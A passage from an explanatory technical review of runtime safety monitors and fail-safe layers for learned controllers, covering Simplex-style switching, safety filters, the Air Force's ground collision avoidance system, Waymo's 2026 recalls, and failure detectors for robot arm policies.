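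Miller and colleagues therefore treat the switch itself as something to optimise. They give a reward for each step in which the primary controller is in charge and a penalty for entering an unsafe state, and use reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to find the switching rule with the highest total. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. For a system with n states and a largest reward r per step, they prove that a penalty of

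r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

is large enough. If the best achievable total is then not negative, the rule that achieves it is safe, and no safe rule earns more. In their experiments γ was 0.995, the reward was 1 and most runs lasted up to 400 steps, which they used in place of n. This gives a penalty of about 1,500, against a maximum possible total of 200 from rewards.

They tested the method in simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, some with obstacles. The learned switch caused no collisions, even from starting positions it had not been trained on, whereas the look-ahead rules sometimes did. It often raised the primary controller's share of time in control by more than 50 percent. In two of the five scenarios, however, the reachability rule kept the primary controller in control for longer than the learned switch did. The comparison also provides little evidence about the repaired rule,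 because R was too hard to compute in all but the simplest scenario and the look-ahead rules used S instead.

The theorem applies to an exactly optimal switching rule, but training produces a neural network that only approximates one. The evidence that this network is safe therefore comes from simulations, the same kind of evidence that was not enough to make the primary controller trustworthy. The extra freedom also depends on the primary controller acting correctly in states where the fallback cannot help. If developers retrain the primary controller, they have to retrain and retest the switch, whereas a monitor that tests against R needs no change.

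### Returning control

A monitor that hands control back as soon as the system re-enters T can cause rapid switching, known as chattering. Suppose the car triggers its fallback at 47.0 m and the primary controller holds 20 m/s during the half-second switch. Braking then starts at 37.0 m, early enough to stop the car 3.7 m short of the obstacle. When the car has slowed to 5 m/s, it is 5.75 m from the obstacle and back in T. If the monitor hands control back there and the primary controller accelerates, the fallback has to take over again at once, and the car lurches towards the obstacle in short bursts. Each burst is safe, but Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

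A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular position or a human decision. According to Phan and colleagues, the traditional Simplex design never returns control to the primary controller, which keeps the machine safe but leaves its task unfinished. In their Neural Simplex design, the monitor either simulates the primary controller for a set number of steps and returns control only if the simulation triggers no new switch, or waits until the state is far enough from the boundary of T. They used the simulation rule for a balancing pendulum and an artificial pancreas, and the distance rule for a rover driving among obstacles. Neither rule affects safety, because the monitor keeps checking and can switch again.

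Neural Simplex also retrains the primary controller while the fallback is in charge. The neural network keeps proposing commands, but they do not reach the machine. A simulator predicts what each command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the machine out of R. The aim is to return control to a network that is less likely to repeat its mistake.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways for a network to learn from its unrecoverable commands, using pendulum controllers and two learning algorithms. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own command and a large penalty. After a million training steps, they tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting positions. Those trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every test, while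 those trained with penalties never did. A network trained only on corrected commands apparently does not learn which ones to avoid. The result comes from one simple machine, but it suggests that a fail-safe layer can keep training from correcting a controller's faults.

### Checking a fallback's plan at run time

Classic Simplex requires a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. If a machine's dynamics and safety limits are linear, they can derive both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a standard type of matrix problem. Nonlinear systems have no comparably direct method, according to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). The paper's design, from the same university group as Neural Simplex, accepts an unverified fallback and checks each plan the fallback produces before using it.

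At every step, the primary controller proposes one command. The fallback extends it into a plan that should end in a state where the machine can safely remain. For the car, a plan might be to continue at 20 m/s for 0.1 s and then brake to a standstill. The monitor simulates the plan, or computes all its possible outcomes if there is uncertainty. If the machine stays safe throughout the plan and remains safe indefinitely after it ends, the monitor stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that passed. The car would then start braking.

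The same step-by-step argument shows that this design is safe. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one to follow. Miller and colleagues list this design as safe only if every state in S is recoverable. The proof by Mehmood and colleagues does not need that condition, because the check rejects any plan that does not remain safe indefinitely.

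The layer is also proven not to interfere unnecessarily, but under stronger assumptions. The primary controller must issue only recoverable commands, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. A poor fallback therefore reduces performance, not safety. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision. With the checks in place, the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart by flying a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

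The design moves the burden of verification from the fallback to the monitor, which now needs an accurate model and enough computing power to check plans in time. Each plan still needs a safe state in which it can end.

### Filters that adjust each command

A switch replaces the primary controller's command completely. A safety filter changes it only as much as safety requires. The common type uses a control barrier function, a formula h whose value is positive inside a recoverable region and zero at its edge. At each moment, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller wants, subject to

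rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The system may approach the edge, but it must do so more and more slowly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall any further.

For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, d − v²/12. If the brakes respond instantly, the condition limits the car's acceleration to 6(αh/v − 1). With α at 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter has no effect until the obstacle is 60 m away, where the limit falls to 2 m/s², the most the primary controller can command. At 53.3 m the car may no longer accelerate. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s, the filter requires braking at 3 m/s² at 43.3 m and the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 m. Doubling α delays the first intervention to 46.7 m but makes the later braking build up more sharply.

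Hobbs and colleagues compared two switching designs and two filters in a simulation of this kind of approach. The filters intervened more smoothly and avoided chattering, but were slightly more cautious. They also require more computation, because they solve a small optimisation problem at each step and must account for how each command changes h. The main difficulty is finding a suitable h, which takes much the same analysis as finding R. A filter with a known h does not strictly need a fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one in case a disturbance pushes the system out of the region or the optimisation has no solution.

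The Robotarium, a laboratory that runs outside users' code on a group of small robots, is well suited to filtering. Its operators cannot verify every program, and users want the robots to behave as programmed. A filter keeps the robots from colliding while changing their commands as little as possible. But staying close to each command may not give the best overall result, because a series of small corrections may use more time or fuel than one early change of course.

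Shields do a similar job for controllers that choose from a list of separate actions. A shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a state from which no strategy can guarantee safety. Designers identify these actions in advance by treating the problem as a game in which the surroundings may make the worst possible move. This requires a model of the machine and can take a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues add that a controller trained with a shield still needs the shield when it is in use.

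### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016, switches as late as possible. While the pilot flies, the system predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when the path plus a safety buffer would meet the ground. A steep dive does not trigger it as long as the recovery would still clear the terrain. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

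The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions, explains why. The system turns itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a "recovery" while upside down could pull the aircraft into the ground. Needless pull-ups can distract or disorient pilots and tempt them to turn the system off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the system's development, also ranks preventing false alarms above recovering the aircraft.

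This order can save more lives. Suppose an early trigger would prevent 99 percent of crashes but lead a tenth of pilots to turn the system off. It would then prevent about 89 percent of crashes overall, fewer than a later trigger that prevented 98 percent and that every pilot left on.

To find out how late was acceptable, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they felt they had to. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the results led to the rule that an automatic recovery counts as free of nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. All the allowances for delay and error must therefore fit within those 1.5 seconds. In the car example, the full margin of 55.8 m would trigger the fallback about 1.1 seconds before braking became unavoidable, which would meet the same limit.

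Other requirements keep the system from acting when a pull-up would be dangerous or unwelcome, such as during aerial refuelling, on landing or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. They can also select a low-flying mode, which has smaller buffers and offers less protection.

One manoeuvre is enough for an F-16 because of its high thrust. Slower aircraft climb less well but turn tightly, so versions of the system for them also evaluate climbing turns to the left and right. Each additional manoeuvre enlarges R, because a state is recoverable if any one of them works, and the system can wait to intervene until the last one is about to become impossible. Adding fallbacks for different dangers is harder, since avoiding another aircraft could mean flying into the ground. Auto ICAS, a combined system, accounts for both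 dangers when it selects a manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues say that combining systems this way costs much more than using separate modules that deal with the most urgent danger first, but those modules may break a less urgent limit, such as the edge of a permitted area.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights that ended in 2010. With 95 percent confidence, this puts the failure rate under the test conditions below about 1 in 560. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also explains that the system can prevent 98 percent of the crashes it was designed to stop, a figure often quoted as its reliability. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent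 of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The FAA VAIL Project makes the stronger claim that the F-16 has had no crash of this type in the more than eight years since the system was installed. It counts loss of consciousness among the causes of such crashes, so the Thunderbirds crash contradicts the claim unless that jet lacked the system or had it turned off.

The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

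Designers of driverless machines can copy Auto GCAS's late trigger more easily than its order of priorities. When Auto GCAS cannot verify its sensor data, it leaves control with the pilot, who is usually conscious and competent. In a driverless car, the same rule would leave an unverified controller in charge just when the monitor had stopped working. A fail-safe layer needs the opposite default, in which the fallback takes over whenever the monitor cannot confirm that the system is inside T. Any sensor fault could then trigger the fallback unnecessarily.

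## Choosing the conditions to monitor

Every switching rule assumes that the monitor can measure the relevant quantities. For a car approaching an obstacle, these are distance and speed, but many failures of learned systems have no obvious measure. For each one, engineers have to find a monitored condition, a measurable fact whose change is a reason to switch to the fallback.

### From a harm to a measurement

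Engineers usually choose the conditions to monitor by starting with a harm and working backwards. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this method with a mobile robot in a factory. Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis, asking how each part of the robot's operation could go wrong, and conclude that the robot must not collide with a person. Before a collision can happen, the person must be closer than the robot's braking distance. A laser measures the distance to every obstacle, so the monitor can compare that distance with the braking distance.

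This works because the laser reading relates directly to the harm, and because it is acceptable for the robot to stop for people and boxes alike. A car's emergency brake, however, should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser reading does not distinguish the two. If the car stopped for everything, it would hardly be usable. A camera image contains enough information to tell them apart, but nobody can write a rule that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The monitor then needs its own learned detector, which may fail in the same way as the one it checks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises the same problem in asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

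Cofer sorts monitors by whether they check the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the state of the whole machine. For an aircraft that steers by camera along a taxiway, an unfamiliar image may lead to a wrong estimate of the centreline, which may make the aircraft drift sideways until a wheel is in the grass. A monitor that checks the images can act earliest, but it will also cause the most unnecessary activations, because most unfamiliar images don't lead the aircraft off the taxiway.

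### Kinds of condition

Physical limits, such as the edge of a runway or an aircraft's minimum flying speed, are the conditions most directly linked to harm. A monitor can check them without identifying why the machine is approaching a limit.

The operating domain is the range of weather, roads and other circumstances that designers built the system to handle. In May 2026 Waymo recalled robotaxis because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. A weather limit is easy to check and does not require the car to judge water depth, but it also rules out trips on roads that would have stayed dry.

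A monitor can also test whether an input is novel, meaning unlike the network's training data. Ferreira and colleagues cite a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network cannot classify it correctly, so the system's reaction must not depend on getting a better answer from the network.

A monitor can detect disagreement between redundant channels without knowing the right answer. The wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise robotaxi was a check of this kind. Disagreement between two channels shows that something is wrong but not which channel to believe. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are right if they can fail in the same way, as two cameras can in fog.

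Monitoring component health can detect faults such as dead pixels, late data or an overheating computer. These faults often have an obvious remedy, such as switching to a spare sensor. Health monitoring misses errors made by a component that is working properly, as happened in the Cruise car.

The last kind of condition is whether the machine can still complete its mission. A delivery drone with 40 percent of its battery left may be flying well, but if the flight home takes 45 percent, it has to land somewhere else.

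### Novel, wrong and dangerous

Designers can test for novelty without knowing the right answer, so it is a convenient proxy for error. Error is in turn a convenient proxy for danger, but both proxies can fail.

When a pedestrian detector trained in summer first encounters a person in a heavy coat and hood, a good novelty monitor should flag the image, because it differs from the training data in a way that could well matter. The detector may still find the person correctly. If the monitor stopped the car each time, the car would stop constantly during the first cold week of the year. A spare camera would not help, because it would capture the same unfamiliar clothing.

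A network can also make errors on familiar images. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best network on Cityscapes scored 84.5 percent for overlap, which is the area where the network and the correct labels agree divided by the total area that either marks, averaged over the categories. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so even a perfect novelty detector would have accepted them all, including those the network mislabeled.

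An output can also be wrong but harmless. If the network labels the dog a pedestrian, the car still brakes, as it should, but if the network labels the dog as road surface, the car drives on. A monitor can distinguish the dangerous error from the harmless one only if it accounts for how the rest of the car will use the label.

How long an error lasts also matters. If a wrong estimate turns a taxiing aircraft 5 degrees off course at 10 m/s, the aircraft moves 9 cm sideways in a tenth of a second and 4.4 m in five seconds. The larger deviation may be acceptable on a wide runway but may put a wheel off a narrow taxiway.

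Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, whether or not the input was novel. But a monitor that does this well can still miss danger. It would not have caught Waymo's flood problem, in which the car detected the water but reacted too weakly. To find out whether a monitor detects danger, engineers have to test it as part of the whole machine.

### The aircraft-taxiing demonstration of 2020

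Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built its demonstration for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The fail-safe layer had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it needlessly on the runway, where it would be an obstacle. The team deliberately created bad controllers by training one network only on morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, and training another only on afternoon images and running it at noon.

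Three monitors used conventional methods to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, its sideways distance from the centreline. The preferred monitor added up velocity readings from GPS. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, a second monitor found the painted line with edge and pattern detection. If both were unavailable, a third used the aircraft's measured accelerations to update the last good estimate.

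The order makes sense because small velocity and acceleration errors accumulate at different rates. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s (the figures are illustrative) puts the estimated position off by 3 m after a minute. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt², so an error of 0.01 m/s² amounts to half a metre after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute. Inertial measurements can therefore cover a short gap but not a long one. The vision monitor's estimate also served to reset the GPS position before its error grew too large.

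The layer could issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. It chose between them based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked. If the aircraft is 5 degrees off course at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop and drifts another 2.2 m sideways. At half the speed, it needs a quarter of the distance and drifts about half a metre. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, which can make a halt unnecessary.

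A fourth monitor tested whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. The system decided when to intervene based on the aircraft's position, and used this monitor mainly to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting.

Cofer reports that the layer kept the aircraft safe despite the defective networks. He gives no rates for departures from the pavement or needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably. The monitors measured the aircraft's position regardless of what had misled the network, so nobody had to list afternoon light as a danger. This was possible because the harm depended on the aircraft's position, which sensors other than the network's camera could measure.

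The programme next took on avoiding other aircraft in flight, where halting was not an option. Cofer's plan replaced the halt command with a baseline avoidance function, whose manoeuvres the layer could use instead of the network's. The safety condition also became harder to check, because keeping a safe separation depends on assumptions about what the other aircraft will do. In a later survey, Ferreira and colleagues questioned whether novelty, the measure used by the fourth monitor, indicates error. More recent work has added conditions unrelated to the vehicle's immediate safety.

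### Whether the mission can still succeed

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, consider commands that are safe at every moment but make the mission fail, such as one that skips a required checkpoint. They describe a mission by its checkpoints, goal, restricted regions and remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, their monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted state satisfies the driving-safety limits (distance to other vehicles, time to collision and distance from the road's edge) and still allows the car to finish the mission. Otherwise, a fallback keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

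They injected faulty commands into a highway simulator and ran each design 108 times.

| What the monitor checks | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that broke a restricted region | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Current mission state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicted driving safety | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Driving safety, Simplex design | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
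| Predicted driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The percentages are uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. As expected, the monitors of driving safety detected no mission faults, because they had no information about the mission. The monitor of the current mission state detected 41 percent of the faults and activated the fallback about 30 times a run, but the system completed no more missions with it than with no monitor at all. It was often too late to recover by the time a rule was visibly broken.

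A separate test of how far ahead the monitor should look supports the same conclusion, because choosing the monitor with the highest detection rate would have led to the fewest completed missions. With a look-ahead of one step, the monitor detected 97 percent of the faults, but the car completed only 52 percent of its missions. With eight steps, detection fell to 75 percent and completion rose to 73 percent.

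Tsai and Hariri also tested a neural network trained on highway driving but not on these missions. In 36 runs of each design, it completed 28 percent of its missions without a monitor, 25 percent with a driving-safety monitor and 75 percent with the full monitor.

They then analysed 30 runs in which the full design failed. In all 30, the fallback activated but was insufficient. They conclude that the remaining failures are due mainly to a weak fallback and less to poor detection. The evidence only partly supports this. In 9 of the 30 runs, the monitor also detected the mission fault late or not at all. The fallback also activated more than five times in an average run, so it may have activated in many successful runs too. If it did, its activation in every failed run is weaker evidence that a weak fallback was the main problem.

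Of the 30 failures, 24 involved a breach of driving safety, often in dense traffic, where slowing down in lane may be a poor response. The switching rule may also contribute, because it checks driving safety against fixed limits over a short look-ahead, and Miller and colleagues showed that this kind of rule is unsafe. In either case, a better detector alone would not have prevented most of these failures. Monitoring a condition is useful only if the fallback can still respond effectively when the condition changes.

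### Waymo's recalls of 2026

A closed motorway lane is a restricted region in much the same sense. A car can drive through one without hitting anything, so a monitor that checked only physical limits might not detect a problem. Closed lanes are also a good test of the method's underlying assumption that designers can list in advance the conditions that matter.

In April 2026, Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to the filing, the robotaxis failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, it had installed software that recognised construction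 zones better and gave them higher priority.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software again. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident that led to the ban, in which a robotaxi tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that none of the eleven closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or injury. The regulator was concerned about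 the workers and equipment in closed lanes.

The other recall that day covered the same number of vehicles and concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Rivers writes that the cars failed to stay stopped for the officers' signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. Waymo completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

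The recalls suggest that Waymo had planned for road works and police officers, which drivers' handbooks cover. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a fleet that keeps meeting situations for which it has "no script", but the car at the junction followed the officer's directions, and the car at the flood detected the water. The designers had mostly missed details: which arrangements of signs and cones count as a closure, which hazard takes priority when two conflict, how strongly to react and when to stop reacting.

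In the hand-signal recall, the reaction ended too early. If the monitored condition is "an officer is signalling stop", the reaction ends as soon as a lorry blocks the view. The condition should be "an officer has signalled stop and nobody has since released the car", which requires memory and a latch like the one that prevents chattering. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar, earlier problem in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then set off before it had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the remedy for the school bus problem had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

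The patrol cars are a better example of a condition that may be missing from the list. In a "traffic break", officers weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan writes that he had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down anyway the first time he encountered it. He lists other cases, such as someone other than a police officer waving a car through a red light, and expects companies to solve them one by one as they arise.

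These incidents are few for a fleet of more than 4,000 cars, and Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A list can therefore have gaps and still allow a low accident rate. But the closed-lane incidents continued after two rounds of corrections, which suggests that adding "closed lane" to the list is not enough to prevent them.

### Detecting what nobody listed

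Open-ended novelty detection responds to anything sufficiently unlike the training data, so it is meant to catch conditions the designer did not foresee, such as a dog, an overturned lorry or a traffic break. Some check of this kind is hard to do without for a machine in an open environment.

Its main drawback is unnecessary activations. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 would cause a dangerous error, and that a detector flags 95 percent of those scenes and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises about a thousand false alarms for each correct one. A car that passes through 1,000 distinct scenes an hour would have ten unnecessary activations an hour. To reduce that to one in a hundred hours, the detector would have to flag at most one harmless scene in 100,000. A threshold that strict would probably miss many of the dangerous scenes.

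Some of Waymo's failures might not have looked novel. Cones and police cars are familiar objects, so a detector that examines one image at a time could find nothing unusual in a traffic break, because the unusual part is how the patrol cars move. A junction under manual control looks like any other junction if the officer is hidden.

A mild reaction makes false alarms less disruptive, which is why the taxiing demonstration included a slow command. Waymo's June software likewise reduced speed when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing makes a collision with a worker less likely and less severe. But a slower car can still enter a closed lane, and at least eleven did so that autumn.

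## Predicting failure before it happens

A monitor cannot keep a car out of a closed lane if it responds only once the car is among the cones. The lead time, which is the time between a warning and the failure, must be long enough for the system to switch to the fallback and for the fallback to carry out its manoeuvre.

### Listing failures and forecasting them

Engineers use the phrase "failure prediction" for two activities. The first is working out, at design time, how a machine could fail. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list how each component could fail and trace the consequences for the whole machine. One entry for a robot arm might be that the camera freezes, the arm keeps moving on an old image, and the gripper closes beside the part. The hazard analysis of the factory robot was also design-time work. The second activity is forecasting whether a failure is about to happen,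 such as whether the camera will freeze in the next two seconds. This requires measurements from the running machine, so neither design-time method can do it.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that design-time work is often not enough for learned perception. A network learns from examples, so engineers have no complete specification to check it against. They also cannot easily trace why it gave a particular output or test every input it may receive, and it can be wrong with high confidence. Even a simple task can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot trained to put a square piece on a peg. It dropped the piece early or late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted on the peg at various angles.

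The design-time list is still needed for testing. A monitor that detects one kind of failure well may miss another, so Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing it against every threat the safety analysis identifies.

### From a score to an alarm

A run-time predictor computes a score and triggers an action if the score exceeds a threshold. Most recent experiments use robot arms whose primary controller is a learned policy, a network that turns observations into movements. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the pot on the stove" as input.

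The score can come from the policy's inputs. Xu and colleagues train a second network on camera images and robot positions from successful runs only. The network converts typical observations into values that follow a bell curve around zero, so unusually large values mean the robot is in a situation unlike those in the successful runs.

The policy's internal activity can also be used to predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes the numbers in the policy's last layer, just before they become a movement, and outputs a failure score. Its designers had noticed that these numbers fell in the same region whenever a policy was failing, even on different tasks. They trained the network on successful and failed runs.

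A policy's planned actions can also help predict failure. A policy may plan 50 movements, carry out the first five and then plan again, so the remaining 45 movements of the old plan overlap with the new one. When a run is going well, the two plans usually agree. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) measure the disagreement between plans relative to the arm's speed, because an error of a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise motion. They combine this score with the distance between the numbers in the policy's last layer and those it produced on its training data. Neither score requires data from failed runs.

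### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Suppose engineers have 99 successful runs that they did not use to train the detector, and they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of successful runs. They record the highest score in each run, because a single reading above the threshold raises an alarm. They then set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 scores.

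To see why this works, add one new successful run. If it resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 in 100. In general, with n successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score in place

(n + 1)(1 − α),

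rounded up to a whole number. A target of 5 percent therefore needs at least 19 successful runs, and a target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed failures. Even a detector that produced random numbers would meet it, raising an alarm in 5 percent of successful runs and about 5 percent of failed ones. The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. With one particular set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be between about 2 and 10 percent.

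Both Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* vary the threshold during the run, because scores may normally be higher at some stages of a task than at others. Seligmann and colleagues keep it constant, because a threshold tied to elapsed time does not suit tasks that vary greatly in length.

All these versions assume exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues tested detectors on runs that violated this assumption. They had a two-armed robot fold a red towel, then gave it a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In another task, wiping up a spill, they replaced the white and grey towels used in training with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, most detectors performed worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every run, including the successful ones.

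Recalibrating on successes from the changed setting helped, but the robot rarely succeeded there, and somebody has to know that the setting has changed. The researchers also point out that the successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. In simulation, moving a camera up by 10 cm during the run did not cause the same trouble, so the threshold can still work when an assumption is broken, but without the guarantee. *SAFE* calibrates its threshold on familiar tasks and then applies it to new ones, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the tasks for which the detector is most needed.

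### How well the detectors work

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 50 percent. Their best scores averaged about 76 percent in simulation, with 2,000 test runs per task, and about 74 percent on the real robot, with 50 per task. These figures use the best of several scores in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the results show that a detector can recognise many failures without prior examples of failure.

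*SAFE* measures its detector by AUC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. The better version of the detector averaged 78 percent on unfamiliar tasks across four simulated combinations of policy and test suite, compared with 74 percent for the best alternative. The detector took less than a millisecond per step.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object to the way such detectors learn. If a robot works normally for ten seconds and then drops a pot, *SAFE* labels all ten seconds as failure. They instead checked runs frame by frame and marked when each failure began. To limit the labelling, they first trained their detector on signs of trouble in the proposed actions, such as freezing or erratic motion. They then marked the runs it was least certain about and trained it on those.

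They also retested the earlier detectors under harder conditions, training on three tasks and testing on seven, whereas *SAFE* had trained on seven and tested on three. The table gives the AUC for whole runs on unfamiliar tasks.

| Policy | SAFE, original test | SAFE, retest | Score from Xu and colleagues, retest | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 73% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| π0 | 73% | 68% | 67% | 82% |
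| π0-FAST | 80% | 70% | 81% | 83% |

Precise labels helped considerably for π0, but on OpenVLA all three detectors performed close to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that their method loses a signal on OpenVLA because the model outputs one movement at a time and its plans do not overlap. The drop in SAFE's results suggests that a detector for general-purpose robots needs failures from a wide range of tasks.

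In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a policy's internal activity into thousands of features. They name a feature only if it is active almost exclusively when some recorded fact is true, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close". If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active but the one for being near the bowl does not, their monitor can report that the gripper closed too early. On one policy in simulation, the monitor detected 99 percent of failures, with false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs. A monitor that used all the internal activity detected 95 percent, with false alarms in 6 percent.

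Half of those alarms came at least 10 steps after the failure had begun, so this was mostly early detection rather than prediction. On a real robot, the main monitor's results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The operator had ended failing runs after about two seconds, which left little failure data to learn from. The best variant still detected 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a lid, typically two seconds before the operator intervened, with one false alarm.

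### Prediction or just waiting

In many tests of failure detectors, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Long runs are therefore mostly failures, and a detector can score well simply by raising an alarm late. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *EgoOddball* by replacing a detector's score with a step count that used no data from the robot.

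Li and colleagues compared the clock with FIPER, a detector that combines the novelty of the images with the policy's uncertainty about its next actions. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. On the PushT task, where every failed run lasted the full 38 steps, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 97 percent and FIPER reached 71 percent. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock scored 96.5 percent when successful runs stopped at success and 50 percent when they continued to the time limit.

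A fairer test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53 percent on PushT and between 55 and 67 percent on three other tasks, so it has some early information, but far less than a reader would expect from the headline scores. The clock also loses its advantage on measures that give less credit to later alarms, such as the main one in *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor that predicts risk from the robot's actions. On such a measure, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER.

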